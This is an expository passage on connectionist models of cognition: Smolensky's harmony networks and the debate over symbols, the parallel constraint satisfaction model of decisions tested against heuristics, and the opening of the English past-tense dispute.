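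Hypothesis 8c is incompatible with this compromise. If a network exactly carried out a program about current and voltage, that program would be a complete, formal and precise description at the conceptual level, but under 8c intuition has no such description. Smolensky writes that connectionism would have suffered "a genuine defeat" if the compromise turned out to be correct.

Researchers also run networks on ordinary computers, using programs that follow explicit rules. The symbols in these programs stand for activations and weights. An instruction to multiply the activation of unit 12 by 0.3 is a rule, but engineers do not think about circuits in those terms. Each kind of machine can imitate the other, so running a network on a rule-following computer does not show that rules are fundamental. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can state the exact laws of intuition in the concepts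 that people think with.

### Ohm's law without a rule

If intuition has no exact laws at the conceptual level, Smolensky has to explain why some skilled judgements fit exact laws so well. His main example is a network that he and Mary Riley built to answer questions about one simple circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases.

In this circuit a battery drives a current through two resistors, one after the other. Suppose the second resistance (R₂) goes up, while the battery's voltage (V) and the first resistance (R₁) stay the same. A student would reason that the total resistance (R) goes up, so the current (I) must go down. The same current flows through both resistors, so the voltage across the first one (V₁) goes down too. Since the two voltages must add up to the battery's, the voltage across the second one (V₂) goes up.

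The network has feature units that represent whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. It also has units that Smolensky calls knowledge atoms, each of which stands for one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Ohm's law for a single resistor relates three quantities, and each can change in three ways. Of the 27 combinations, only 13 are possible. For example, the voltage can stay the same while the current falls and the resistance rises, but not while both rise. The network has atoms for the possible combinations but no unit that represents the law itself.

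The connections between the atoms and the feature units run both ways, and each is a soft constraint, which counts for or against an outcome but can be outweighed. An active atom pushes the feature units towards its own combination of values, and feature units that fit an atom push it to become active. The question fixes some of the feature units. The others change their values hundreds of times until the network settles, meaning that its activations stop changing.

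Smolensky measures how well a state of the network fits together by its harmony, H. In the version of the theory he published in 1986, each active atom contributes

strength × [(agreeing features − disagreeing features) ÷ (all features in its combination) − κ]

and H is the sum of these contributions. Inactive atoms contribute nothing. The number κ (kappa) sets how good the match has to be before activating an atom raises the total.

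For simplicity, each quantity here is one feature, every strength is 1, and κ is 0.5. An atom whose three features all agree with the current state contributes 3/3 − 0.5 = 0.5 to harmony. An atom with one disagreeing feature would contribute (2 − 1)/3 − 0.5, or about −0.17, so harmony is higher if that atom stays off. Each law that an answer obeys therefore adds 0.5, and each law it breaks adds nothing. The table compares the correct answer and a wrong answer to the question about R₂. The total resistance goes up in both.

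| Law | Correct: I down, V₁ down, V₂ up | Wrong: I same, V₁ same, V₂ up |
|---|---|---|
| R = R₁ + R₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V = V₁ + V₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| V₁ = I × R₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V₂ = I × R₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V = I × R | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmony | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The correct answer scores higher than any other answer to this question. The network looks for it by a random search that gradually becomes less random. A number called the computational temperature, T, controls the randomness. If the network spends long enough at one temperature, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(H/T), so the correct answer in the table is e^(1/T) times as likely as the wrong one. That is about 3 times as likely at T = 1, 55 times at T = 0.25 and 22,000 times at T = 0.1. If T has unlimited time to fall towards zero, the network is certain to end up at the correct answer.

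If the network is given only sensible questions and enough time to answer each one, its answers always obey Ohm's law. It also settles on the parts of an answer one after another, in essentially the same order as a program that applies the laws one at a time.

If the network has to cool too quickly, it may break some of the laws and stop at a state like the wrong answer in the table. If the question leaves out what happens to R₁, several answers obey all the laws, and the network settles on one of them. The network differs most clearly from a rule-based program when the question is contradictory. If the question also states that the current goes up, no answer can obey all five laws. The best answers obey three, for a harmony of 1.5, and some of these break Ohm's law. A program that reasons by strict logic can deduce anything from contradictory premises, whereas the network still finds an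 answer that fits as much as possible.

Linguists distinguish between a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) and what the speaker actually says (performance). Smolensky applies this distinction to the network. Ohm's law describes the network's competence, which is how it would answer well-posed questions if it had unlimited time. Soft constraints produce the answers it actually gives (its performance), including some that violate Ohm's law.

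Like the unit that recognises Anna, the circuit network follows a law without storing a statement of it. It is weaker evidence about how engineers think, because its designers built the expertise in by hand and Smolensky reports no comparison with human answers. One could also say that the network does store Ohm's law, as a list of cases.

In another of his examples, researchers asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as whether the room had a window or a toilet, and set the network's connection weights from the statistics of their answers. Given a ceiling and an oven as input, the network settles on a state that also includes a coffee pot and a coffee cup, but no fireplace or computer. It has no unit for kitchens or bathrooms. A typical bathroom is a state whose harmony is higher than that of similar states, such as a bathroom without a bathtub. Smolensky concludes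 that the network behaves as though it had a stored description of a bathroom, although the description is only a convenient summary of how its units interact.

### Critics and replies

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, criticised the room network because each of its features describes a single room. A butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and a list of its contents cannot express that. He suspected that a network able to recognise a butler's pantry would have to be built from scratch.

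The published version of his commentary adds an example about NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce written English. An English speaker who is told that the letter Q in Chinese names stands for the sound "ch" can use the fact at once when reading aloud. She clearly doesn't do this by instantly adjusting thousands of connections.

Smolensky's article suggests an answer to the example about Q. A network that could process language could store the sentence about Q as a pattern of activation, recall it when a Q appeared, and act on it. People can memorise a sentence by repeating it a few times, but they need long practice to develop connections that do the same job without recall. This account fits how people learn such conventions, though, as Smolensky admitted, nobody in 1988 could build such a network. Large language models now do something similar when they apply a convention that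 a user explains in one sentence, without any change to their weights. For the example about the pantry, Smolensky could only point to early research, some of it his own, on how patterns of activation might represent structures with parts.

The philosopher Stephen Stich welcomed the theory but thought its consequences were more radical than Smolensky allowed. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich compares mental symbols to caloric, the elastic fluid that Lavoisier believed caused heat. For decades the caloric theory yielded good explanations and increasingly accurate predictions. Then the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, did better, and scientists concluded that caloric did not exist. Stich argues that if exact laws hold only for units, we should conclude that mental symbols do not exist either.

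He grants that a false theory can be about real things. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but not that there were no planets. So the question is whether anything in a network corresponds to the old symbols. In a symbolic model, learning about echidnas adds a symbol that refers to them. In a network, it changes weights throughout and, according to Stich, typically leaves no identifiable group of units that refers to echidnas.

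Smolensky rejects the idea that connectionism should replace theories at the conceptual level. He thinks a successful lower-level theory usually explains why the higher-level theory works in some cases and fails in others. The overlapping patterns in his coffee example are a candidate for what Stich could not find, because they serve many of the functions of a symbol. Stich gives no measurements to show that such patterns are absent from trained networks, and NETtalk's separate patterns for vowels and consonants are some evidence against Stich's view.

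Antony and Levine (1988), in *On the proper treatment of the connection between connectionism and symbolism*, argue that Smolensky cannot occupy this middle ground. If the patterns guide what the network does, then the network implements a symbolic process. If they don't, a symbolic theory predicts the network's answers correctly but gives a false explanation of them. This dilemma leaves out the possibility that the patterns guide the network only roughly. A pattern for coffee could have real effects even if no exact law about coffee describes them.

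The linguist Alan Prince and the psychologist Steven Pinker defended symbolic models more directly in *Subsymbols aren't much good outside of a symbol-processing architecture* (1988), denying that such models depend on everyday concepts. Since the 1950s linguists have analysed speech sounds into features that ordinary speakers have never heard of, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. These features are finer than everyday concepts, yet linguists state rules about them. Evidence that intuition depends on fine-grained features is therefore not evidence against rules.

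This objection exposes a gap in Smolensky's argument. He had limited what he called the symbolic paradigm to computer models in the style of artificial intelligence, which excluded linguistics, and he remarked that much work in linguistics fell on his own side of the divide. Prince and Pinker call this exclusion untenable. At the least, it means that his argument does not count against a large class of rule-based theories. Someone who rejects 4b can still accept 4a, and hold that the mind unconsciously applies rules about features that nobody consciously thinks about.

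They also question whether the lower level always gives the better explanation. Researchers often wire networks by hand and adjust them until they behave correctly, and the higher-level theory explains why they chose that wiring. For example, Ohm's law, not the general theory of networks, explains why the circuit network has atoms for some combinations and not for others.

Smolensky concedes that network models often borrow their features from existing theories, and that connectionism cannot replace those theories in the short term. He suggests two ways to become less dependent on them. Researchers could study the representations that hidden units develop during training, which no theorist chooses in advance. They could also work backwards from human judgements, for instance by using people's similarity ratings to determine what patterns the network should use. He judges that such work has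 so far had "at best modest success".

### Smolensky's own doubts

Smolensky was more cautious about connectionism than some of these exchanges suggest. Near the beginning of the article, he says it is far from clear whether networks have enough computing power for high-level thinking. He finds it equally unclear whether they offer a sound basis for modelling human behaviour, because they are hard to compare in detail with experimental data. He doubts that they can contribute to the study of competence, because their general properties are hard to analyse. He also doubts that anything like the networks of the day could model real neurons. He adds that many existing methods of studying the mind would remain useful even if connectionism succeeded completely.

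Smolensky thought it very likely that networks would contribute at least as much as symbolic models to explaining high-level human performance. He also thought they would likely bring the most significant progress in several thousand years on understanding the relation between mind and body. But he thought a substantial empirical test of the connectionist hunch was probably at least a decade away.

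Later networks have largely removed the doubt about computing power, since they hold conversations and write working programs. These abilities do not settle whether 8c is true. A network could succeed through processes that have an exact description in familiar concepts, so testing 8c requires looking inside the network.

### Symbols and networks together

Smolensky's later work gives symbols a larger role. Part of it is optimality theory, which he proposed in 1993 with Prince, one of his critics. The theory treats a grammar as a set of conflicting constraints that speakers can violate. One constraint is that a syllable should not end in a consonant, and another is that speakers should pronounce every consonant in a word. The word "cat" cannot satisfy both. The second constraint ranks higher in English, so English speakers keep the final "t", while speakers of a language with the opposite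 ranking might drop it.

Optimality theory keeps the circuit network's principle that the best available compromise wins. But its constraints apply to symbolic structures such as syllables, and they are strictly ranked instead of having numerical strengths. One violation of a higher-ranked constraint counts for more than any number of violations of a lower-ranked one. A linguist can therefore work out the winning form by hand, without simulating a network.

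In *The Harmonic Mind* (2006), Smolensky and the linguist Géraldine Legendre combine such grammars with networks in a single theory. They represent symbolic structures in a network using tensor products, a mathematical way of building patterns of activation that have parts. Symbols then describe what the network represents and which output has the highest harmony, but the equations that govern the units are still needed to describe how the network arrives at that output from moment to moment.

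This restatement gives up part of 8c by allowing that symbolic rules can accurately describe what a speaker knows. The 1988 article had treated conceptual descriptions of intuition mainly as approximations. Smolensky keeps the rest of 8c, still denying that the mind produces a sentence by applying those rules one after another. In *Neurocompositional Computing* (2022), he and four colleagues extend the approach to artificial intelligence. They argue that human thought gets its power from both structures built from reusable parts and continuous numerical processing, and that recent deep networks have improved partly by acquiring a limited form of this structure.

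## A network model of choosing between options

Smolensky did not test his circuit network against human answers, but psychologists who study decisions have built similar networks and compared them with thousands of human choices. *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks* (Glöckner and Betsch, 2008) proposes one such network, the parallel constraint satisfaction model, as an account of how people choose between options. The main competing accounts are rules that specify which evidence to consult and how to combine it.

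A typical experiment uses an imaginary stock market. The screen shows two stocks, A and B, and several experts who predict whether each stock will do well (+) or badly (−). It also shows how often each expert has been right, for example 80 times out of 100. Researchers call each expert a cue, meaning a piece of evidence for a choice, and call the share of correct predictions (here .80) the cue's validity.

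Suppose that three experts have validities of .80, .70 and .65. Expert 1 favours A, and the other two favour B.

### Rules for combining the evidence

Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people cannot carry out the long calculations that rational choice theory requires, though he added that the unconscious might be better at them. Psychologists who followed him proposed heuristics, simple rules that save effort by leaving out some of the information or arithmetic.

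The best known is take-the-best, which goes through the cues from most to least valid and stops at the first one that favours one option. Here it stops at Expert 1 and chooses A. Even if ten more experts favoured B, the choice would stay the same, as long as none had a better record than Expert 1. Psychologists call such a rule non-compensatory, because weaker cues cannot make up for a stronger one.

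The equal-weights rule counts the experts on each side and chooses B by two to one. A weighted sum gives the better experts more influence. An expert who is right half the time does no better than chance, so the chance-corrected version subtracts .50 from each validity before adding. A then gets .30 and B gets .20 + .15 = .35.

Researchers usually judge these answers against naive Bayes, a probability calculation that assumes the experts err independently and both stocks started with equal chances. Expert 1 supports A at odds of .80 to .20, or 4 to 1. The other two together support B at odds of (.70/.30) × (.65/.35), or about 4.33 to 1. B is therefore only slightly more likely to be the better choice, with a probability of 52%.

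| Method | For A | For B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Expert 1 | not consulted | A |
| Equal weights | 1 | 2 | B |
| Chance-corrected weighted sum | .30 | .35 | B |
| Naive Bayes (odds) | 4 | 4.33 | B |

Someone who chooses A may have used take-the-best, or may have considered all three experts and given the first one more weight than that expert has in the weighted sum. We often cannot tell which from choices alone.

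### How the network chooses

The model has a node (or unit) for each cue and each option. One further node drives the network and always has an activation of 1. The weight of its link to each cue depends on the cue's validity. Each cue has a positive link to the option it favours and a negative link to the other option. The options inhibit each other through a strong negative link, because the person can pick only one.

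The links between cues and options work in both directions, so an option that gains activation raises the activation of cues that favour it and lowers the activation of cues against it.

Every node except the driver starts at 0. At each step, each node adds up its weighted inputs, and then all the nodes change at once:

If the input is zero or positive: new activation = old × (1 − decay) + input × (ceiling − old)

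If the input is negative: new activation = old × (1 − decay) + input × (old − floor)

A node's activation can range from −1 (the floor) to 1 (the ceiling). The closer it is to the ceiling, the less a given positive input raises it. At each step, a node also loses a share of its activation, called decay, which Glöckner and Betsch usually set at 0.05.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, set decay at 0.10. They use link weights of 0.01 or −0.01 between cues and options and −0.20 between the two options. The weight from the driver to each cue is

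weight = (validity − 0.50)^P

P measures how sensitive a person is to differences in validity. When P is 0, every cue has a weight of 1. When P is 1, the weights are the chance-corrected validities, and values above 1 exaggerate the differences between them.

With P at 1, the three experts have weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. At the first update only the driver is active, so only the cues change, and Expert 1 rises to 0.30. At the second update it rises to 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.48. The options now receive their first input, which is −0.01 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0005 for B and −0.0005 for A.

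| Node | Start | After first update | After second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (favours A) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Expert 2 (favours B) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Expert 3 (favours B) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Option A | 0 | 0 | −0.0005 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |

B has a tiny lead, in line with the weighted sum. From the third update on, the options also affect each other and the cues. A's negative activation, multiplied by the negative link, adds 0.20 × 0.0005 = 0.0001 to B's input. B begins to raise the activation of Experts 2 and 3 and lower that of Expert 1. These effects can increase an early lead, but the cues are still changing, so two updates are not enough to tell which option will win.

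The network has settled once its energy stops changing. Energy measures how badly the activations fit the links, much like Smolensky's harmony with the sign reversed. The model then makes three testable predictions. The person should choose the option with the higher activation, take longer if the network needed more updates, and feel more confident if the gap between the two activations is wide.

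The value of P can change which option leads. In simulations with randomly generated problems, the network agreed with naive Bayes most often, in about 89% of cases, when P was close to 2. If P is 1.9, the weights of the three experts become 0.102, 0.047 and 0.027. Expert 1 then outweighs the other two together, and after two updates A leads by about the same small margin as B did before. As P rises past roughly 1.3, the early lead passes from B, the weighted sum's choice, to A, the choice of take-the-best, although the network stores neither rule.

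Glöckner and Betsch claim that a process of this kind makes all decisions, whether quick or careful. They say that when the network's first result is not consistent enough, people consciously search for, recall or reinterpret evidence, which changes the network that makes the choice. They also point out that a person who looks up only the best expert's opinion will make the same choice as take-the-best, whatever process makes the choice afterwards. Researchers therefore cannot tell how people decide just by observing which information they look up.

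### Revising the evidence

The two-way links imply that people change their view of the evidence as they decide. The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon (not the Simon of the chess studies) had already found such changes, which psychologists call coherence shifts. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), they asked students to judge a libel case.

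In the case, an investor named Smith posted a gloomy message about the software company Quest on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, such as whether the message caused the collapse and whether Smith acted out of spite. They also disagreed on whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

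Before the students heard about Quest, they rated similar points in separate questions about other companies and people. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Although the group was almost evenly divided, three quarters of the students rated their confidence at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale.

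The table gives their average support for Quest's side of the six points, on a scale from −5 to 5. It also includes a smaller repeat of the experiment, in which 19 students rated five of the points twice, a week apart.

| Verdict | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| For Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| For Quest (repeat) | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| For Smith (repeat) | −0.30 | −1.03 |

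The students' opinions also became more closely connected. Holyoak and Simon calculated 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict. Only two were significantly positive before the case, but 20 were afterwards. At first, students who thought the Internet resembled a newspaper were, if anything, slightly more likely to think it also resembled a telephone system (a correlation of .28). By the end, students who accepted one comparison tended to reject the other (a correlation of −.65).

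To test whether the students changed their opinions only to justify a verdict they had already reached, the experimenters told some of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding. While they waited, these students said which side they were leaning towards and rated the points. Their ratings had already shifted about as far as they would by the final verdict.

This is good evidence that the shift comes before a firm decision, though some students may have made up their minds privately by then. Six of the 30 later changed sides, so not all the leanings were fixed. Holyoak and Simon left these six out of the main analysis. Three of the six found for Smith but still rated the points in Quest's favour, which a drive towards coherence would not produce. But *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports later studies in which people who changed their preferred verdict also changed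 their view of the facts to match. The shifts also followed the same pattern when the researchers varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof.

Take-the-best does not predict any of this, because it uses the validities to reach a choice but has no step that alters them. The same is true of equal weights and the weighted sum. A defender of heuristics could add a separate process that revises the evidence, but that process would have to start before the decision is final. The network needs no extra process, because its links carry activation from the evidence to the options and back.

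The amount of revision depends on the settings. With Forst and Glöckner's values, the two options together can change a cue's input by at most 0.02. That is small compared with the 0.30 that Expert 1 receives from the driver when P is 1, but it is a large fraction of the 0.027 that Expert 3 receives when P is 1.9. So the model implies that people revise weak evidence more than strong evidence.

### Tests against the heuristics

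Researchers have often tested take-the-best by asking people which of two cities is larger. The cues include whether a city is a state capital and whether it has a football team in the top league. Glöckner and Betsch describe such experiments with three or six cues, all visible on the screen. A weighted combination of all the cues fitted most people's choices better than take-the-best or equal weights did. Even with six cues, the median decision in one experiment took less than three seconds, which hardly leaves time to weigh and add the cues consciously.

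Take-the-best needs the same number of steps whenever the same cue decides the choice, regardless of the remaining cues. But people were slower and less confident when the remaining cues conflicted with their choice. Coherence shifts also appeared. People who rated the cues before and after thinking about a pair of cities, without choosing between them, changed their ratings.

*Decisions beyond boundaries* (2012), by the same two psychologists, examined what happens when people receive more information. Suppose a fourth expert joins the stock example and agrees with the two who favour B. Anyone who adds up the evidence step by step should now take longer, because there is one more step. The network may settle sooner, because the evidence is less evenly balanced. The experimenters added and removed cues of low validity. People decided faster when the added cues made the evidence more coherent,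 and more slowly when removing cues made it less coherent.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people work through the cues one by one, spending a fixed time on each. They are weaker evidence for the network in particular. In evidence-accumulation models, support for the options builds up until one is far enough ahead, which can happen sooner when the evidence is clear than when it is mixed. Glöckner and Betsch acknowledged in 2008 that their experiments had tested the network against simple heuristics, and that other models might also explain fast choices based on many cues. They argue that accumulation models have trouble explaining coherence shifts, because in most of them the options don't feed back to the evidence.

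Glöckner, Hilbig and Jekel (2014), in *What is adaptive about adaptive decision making?*, compared the network with the idea that people switch strategies to suit their surroundings. When the structure of the task changed, people adapted their choices, as both theories predict, but their decision times, confidence ratings and eye movements fit a single process better than strategy switching. Glöckner and Bröder (2014), in *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues in memory-based decisions*, cite their earlier study, in which networks of this kind described 77.5% of participants better than strategies that rely on one cue.

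### Quick and careful decisions

Most of these experiments asked people to answer quickly, so they could not show whether careful decisions come from the same process. Many psychologists think careful decisions come from a deliberate system that follows rules, separate from the intuitive one. Forst and Glöckner tested this in an online experiment in which 128 people each made 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, the screen showed predictions from four experts and the validity of each expert.

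The researchers told 67 of the participants to decide intuitively, spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and make conscious, reflective decisions. The average decision took 5.6 seconds in the intuitive group and 9.2 seconds in the deliberate group. Members of the deliberate group also described their approach as more conscious. Deliberation slightly improved the choices, which agreed with naive Bayes 91% of the time, compared with 87% in the intuitive group.

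Forst and Glöckner then worked out which model best explained each person's choices, decision times and confidence ratings taken together. They tried one version of the network with P fixed at 1.9 and another with settings fitted to the individual, and penalised the second for its extra flexibility. The network was the best model for 59% of participants.

| Best-fitting model | Intuitive group | Deliberate group | Everyone |
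|---|---|---|---|
| Network (either version) | 63% | 54% | 59% |
| Chance-corrected weighted sum | 24% | 33% | 28% |
| Take-the-best | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Equal weights | 4% | 2% | 3% |

The deliberate group contained a few more people who followed a rule, as one would expect if deliberation means switching to rules, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The researchers also fitted the models on 50 of each person's choices and tested them on the other ten, repeating this until they had tested every choice. The network's share rose to 74% in the intuitive group and 66% in the deliberate group, and again they detected no shift between strategies. The network predicted time and confidence more accurately for the deliberate group, which is the opposite of what one would expect if deliberation relied on step-by-step rules.

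The two groups may still have decided in different ways, even though the study detected no shift. The sample gave the study a good chance of detecting a medium-sized change in strategy, but it could easily have missed a small one. The observed difference was also in the direction the rival theory predicts, with fewer participants using the network and more using weighted sums under deliberation.

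The models were also hard to tell apart. The fitted network matched 93% of all choices, but the weighted sum matched 89%, take-the-best 87% and equal weights 81%. The weighted sum predicted confidence slightly better than the network did. Decision times favoured the network more clearly, because people decided faster when the experts agreed, and a weighted sum takes the same number of steps every time. But the typical correlation between the network's predictions and an individual's decision times was only about .25.

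Glöckner helped create the model he was testing, and he and Forst chose which competing models to include. But they registered their hypotheses in advance, and they published their data so others can try different models. They accept that a model they left out might fit just as well, and say that their result does not justify a general conclusion that intuition and deliberation are the same process.

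Telling people to reflect may not be enough to make them follow a rule. Forst and Glöckner cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people told to deliberate mostly double-checked the information, whereas people told to calculate weighted sums looked at individual items for much longer. People can evidently apply such a rule when asked, but the 2026 experiment suggests that taking more care does not by itself lead most people to do so.

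### The case for several strategies

Other psychologists argue that people have a toolbox of strategies and switch between them. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reviewed studies in which people could see all the information, as in Forst and Glöckner's work. The share of people who relied on a non-compensatory strategy such as take-the-best ranged from 0% to 81%. In one of these studies, take-the-best better described how almost two thirds of the airport customs officers decided which passengers to search.

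Pachur suspected that the number of cues explained much of this variation. People can see at a glance how many objects there are if there are no more than about four, but have to count larger numbers. They might therefore find it easy to combine four pluses and minuses but not eight. He varied the number of cues in two experiments and found that more people used a non-compensatory strategy when there were more cues. Those who still combined all eight were rather slow and made many errors.

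Forst and Glöckner used only four cues, which on this account are especially easy to combine, so their result may not extend to choices with more cues. However, the fast city judgements with six cues suggest that the limit is not exactly four. Pachur also notes that several studies complicate his own position, because cues that take-the-best should ignore still affected the response times and confidence of people whose choices fitted that strategy.

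The two sides also disagree about how people select a strategy. Glöckner and Betsch object that if people decide how to decide, they must also decide how to make that decision, and so on. A single process avoids this regress. Marewski (2010), in *On the Theoretical Precision and Strategy Selection Problem of a Single-Strategy Approach*, replies that supporters of the toolbox have developed several accounts of how people select strategies, and that the network only disguises the problem. He also objects that the network is not completely specified, whereas the heuristics are.

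The later papers largely answered the second complaint by publishing the equations and settings, but the first is still partly justified. Raising P can shift the early lead in the stock example from B to A, so something has to set P for a given person and task. Forst and Glöckner estimate P from each person's answers, which doesn't explain why the person has that value. However, P can change gradually, so experience may adjust it more easily than a choice among separate rules.

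In 2018, the opponents Marewski, Bröder and Glöckner jointly described the controversy in *Some Metatheoretical Reflections on Adaptive Decision Making and the Strategy Selection Problem* and proposed principles for improving the models on both sides.

Showing all the evidence at once also helps because the basic network is poor at combining evidence that arrives piece by piece. A doctor often learns of symptoms one at a time and has to combine each with the earlier ones. Mehlhorn and Jahn (2009), in *Modeling Information Integration with Parallel Constraint Satisfaction*, tried to reproduce this with a related network and compared it with people who had to work out which chemical had made a patient ill. Carrying over the network's activations from one symptom to the next gave practically the same results as resetting them each time, because the newest symptom overwrote the earlier state.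 People, by contrast, diagnosed about 95% of the patients correctly. One remedy is to add a memory to the basic network by keeping old symptoms connected to the driver through links that weaken with time.

### What the nodes stand for

Each node in the stock network stands for a whole expert or a whole stock, whereas Smolensky spread each concept over many units. Glöckner and Betsch's model shares only his idea that many activations change together until the network settles. Its success is therefore evidence for that idea, but not for distributed representation.

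The evidence is too rough to show that the model is exactly right. The model matches most choices but only loosely predicts their timing, which makes it the sort of approximate description that Smolensky thought possible at the conceptual level. An exact model would count against his hypothesis 8c, because it would describe an intuitive judgement completely and precisely in everyday concepts.

The simple nodes make the model easy to inspect. We can list the experts and the weight of each, much as MYCIN could print the rules it had used. But the emerging choice changes the activations, so their final values don't show what the evidence was at the beginning. To explain why the network chose B, we would have to report the original weights, how the activations changed, and the final state.

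## The dispute over the English past tense

Grammar is a harder case for connectionists than the task of choosing between two stocks, which psychologists invented and for which nobody supposes the mind contains a special rule. English speakers add -ed to verbs they have never heard before. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko told children about a man who knew how to "rick", and many said that yesterday he "ricked", a form they cannot have remembered. Berko concluded that the children unconsciously knew one of the rules that a linguist would write in a grammar. Young children also say "goed" and "comed", often after months of correctly saying "went" and "came".

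Rumelhart and McClelland picked the past tense partly because people often cited it as proof that children follow rules. If a network that stored no rule could handle new verbs and also make the same mistakes as children, then neither behavior would be evidence that children had a rule.

### The 1986 network

The network receives the sounds of a verb's stem and produces the sounds of its past tense. It has 460 input units and 460 output units, with a connection from every input to every output and no hidden units. The connections have more than 200,000 weights, which all start at zero. Training corrects them after each error, much as it did for the unit that recognised Anna.

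Coding a word for such a network is difficult because a set of active units has no order. With one unit per sound, "pat", "tap" and "apt" would all activate the same units. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore coded each sound together with its neighbours. If # marks the edge of a word, "came" becomes #ka, kam and am#. Giving each possible triple its own unit would have taken more than 40,000 units, so they described the sounds by a few features, such as whether a sound is a vowel or where in the mouth the speaker makes it. For example, one unit switches on for any vowel between two consonants made by blocking the mouth, as in "came" or "tap". They also switched on some units that nearly fitted the word. This made the patterns for different verbs overlap more, so that what the network learned about one verb carried over to others.

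A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how this can lead to "goed". Each input pattern has one active unit from 1–3, one from 4–6 and one from 7–8. The regular output copies the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so that 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. A single exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on one regular pattern and the exception, and after 20 rounds about 90% of its output units were correct. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was wrongly swapping the exception, because 17 of the 18 patterns had strengthened the swap. With much more training, the weights from units 1 and 4 changed enough to prevent the swap for the exception, and the network got nearly everything right.

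The full network went through the same stages. It was first trained on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through each one ten times. Then 410 more verbs were added, 334 of them regular, and the network was trained on all 420 another 190 times. Its performance on the first irregular verbs dropped at once. For about 20 rounds, forms like "comed" and "camed" were stronger in its output than "came", after which the correct forms became stronger again. By the end it made almost no errors on the verbs it had practised. In children the recovery takes years, and the same child may use the right form and both kinds of wrong form in one conversation.

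The network also matched preschool children in some finer details. Both tended to leave a verb unchanged if it already ended in t or d, and both were especially likely to regularise verbs such as "blow" and much less likely to regularise verbs such as "catch".

Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 rarer verbs that it had never seen. They counted a form as a response if its strength passed a threshold, so one verb could have several responses. Their results for the 72 regular verbs come to this:

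| Response | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong one | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| No form above the threshold | 6 |

The regular ending has three pronunciations, as in "walked", "jogged" and "patted", and the network never used the wrong one. It regularised most of the 14 irregular verbs that were new to it ("digged", "catched"), but it also correctly produced "wept" and "clung". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, or even that there are any.

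### Four objections

Pinker and Prince published the most thorough reply two years later, in *On Language and Connectionism*. They called the model a tour de force because it made exact predictions that others could check, but argued that it was wrong about both English and children.

They first criticized the way the network coded words as triples of sounds. "Slit" and "silt" have no triple in common, although speakers hear them as similar and English has often swapped sounds in this way ("bird" was once "brid"). Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Both contain exactly the same triples, so a network using only triples could not tell them apart. The coding also made some impossible languages easy to learn. The network could learn to pronounce every word backwards as easily as to repeat it, yet no known language forms words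 by reversing them.

Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that their coding was good enough for about 500 common English verbs, and later researchers dropped it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) used an encoder-decoder network, which takes in a word one sound at a time and then produces another the same way, so it has no trouble with the order of sounds. They argue that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms no longer apply to networks of this kind.

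The point about backward words still holds, because encoder-decoder networks can also learn to reverse words. In a public letter, Prince and Pinker (1988) complained that connectionists wanted it both ways. A specific network makes predictions that may fail, they argued, while a device general enough to learn anything explains nothing unless one mentions the rules it has come to implement. This is a fair objection to a theory of why human languages are as they are, but it has less force against a theory of what happens in the head of someone who already speaks English.

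The second objection concerns words that sound alike. The past tense of "ring" is "rang", but that of "wring" is "wrung". The 1986 network received only sounds, so it had to treat both verbs alike. Adding units for meaning would separate them, but Pinker and Prince argue that meaning is the wrong kind of information. "Understand" becomes "understood" although its meaning is unrelated to that of "stand". In baseball, a batter whose high ball is caught has "flied out", never "flown out". Similarly, an army "ringed" a city and a hockey player "high-sticked" the goalie.

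Speakers derive these verbs from nouns (a fly, a ring, a high stick). Pinker and Prince say that irregular past tenses belong to verb roots, and that a verb made from a noun has no such root, so it takes the regular ending whatever it sounds like. A connectionist could give the network a unit that shows whether a verb comes from a noun. This might work, but it would build in a distinction that linguists had found by studying rules.

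The third objection was that many of the network's answers for new verbs were unlike anything people say. By Pinker and Prince's count, it made serious errors on 20 of the 72 regular verbs, or 28%. It produced no answer for "jump" or "soak", and gave "typeded" for "type", "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". They attributed such failures to its lack of a symbol that could stand for any stem, whatever its sounds. The rule "add -ed to the stem" works for every stem, whereas the network could only associate the ending with sounds that had appeared in its training.

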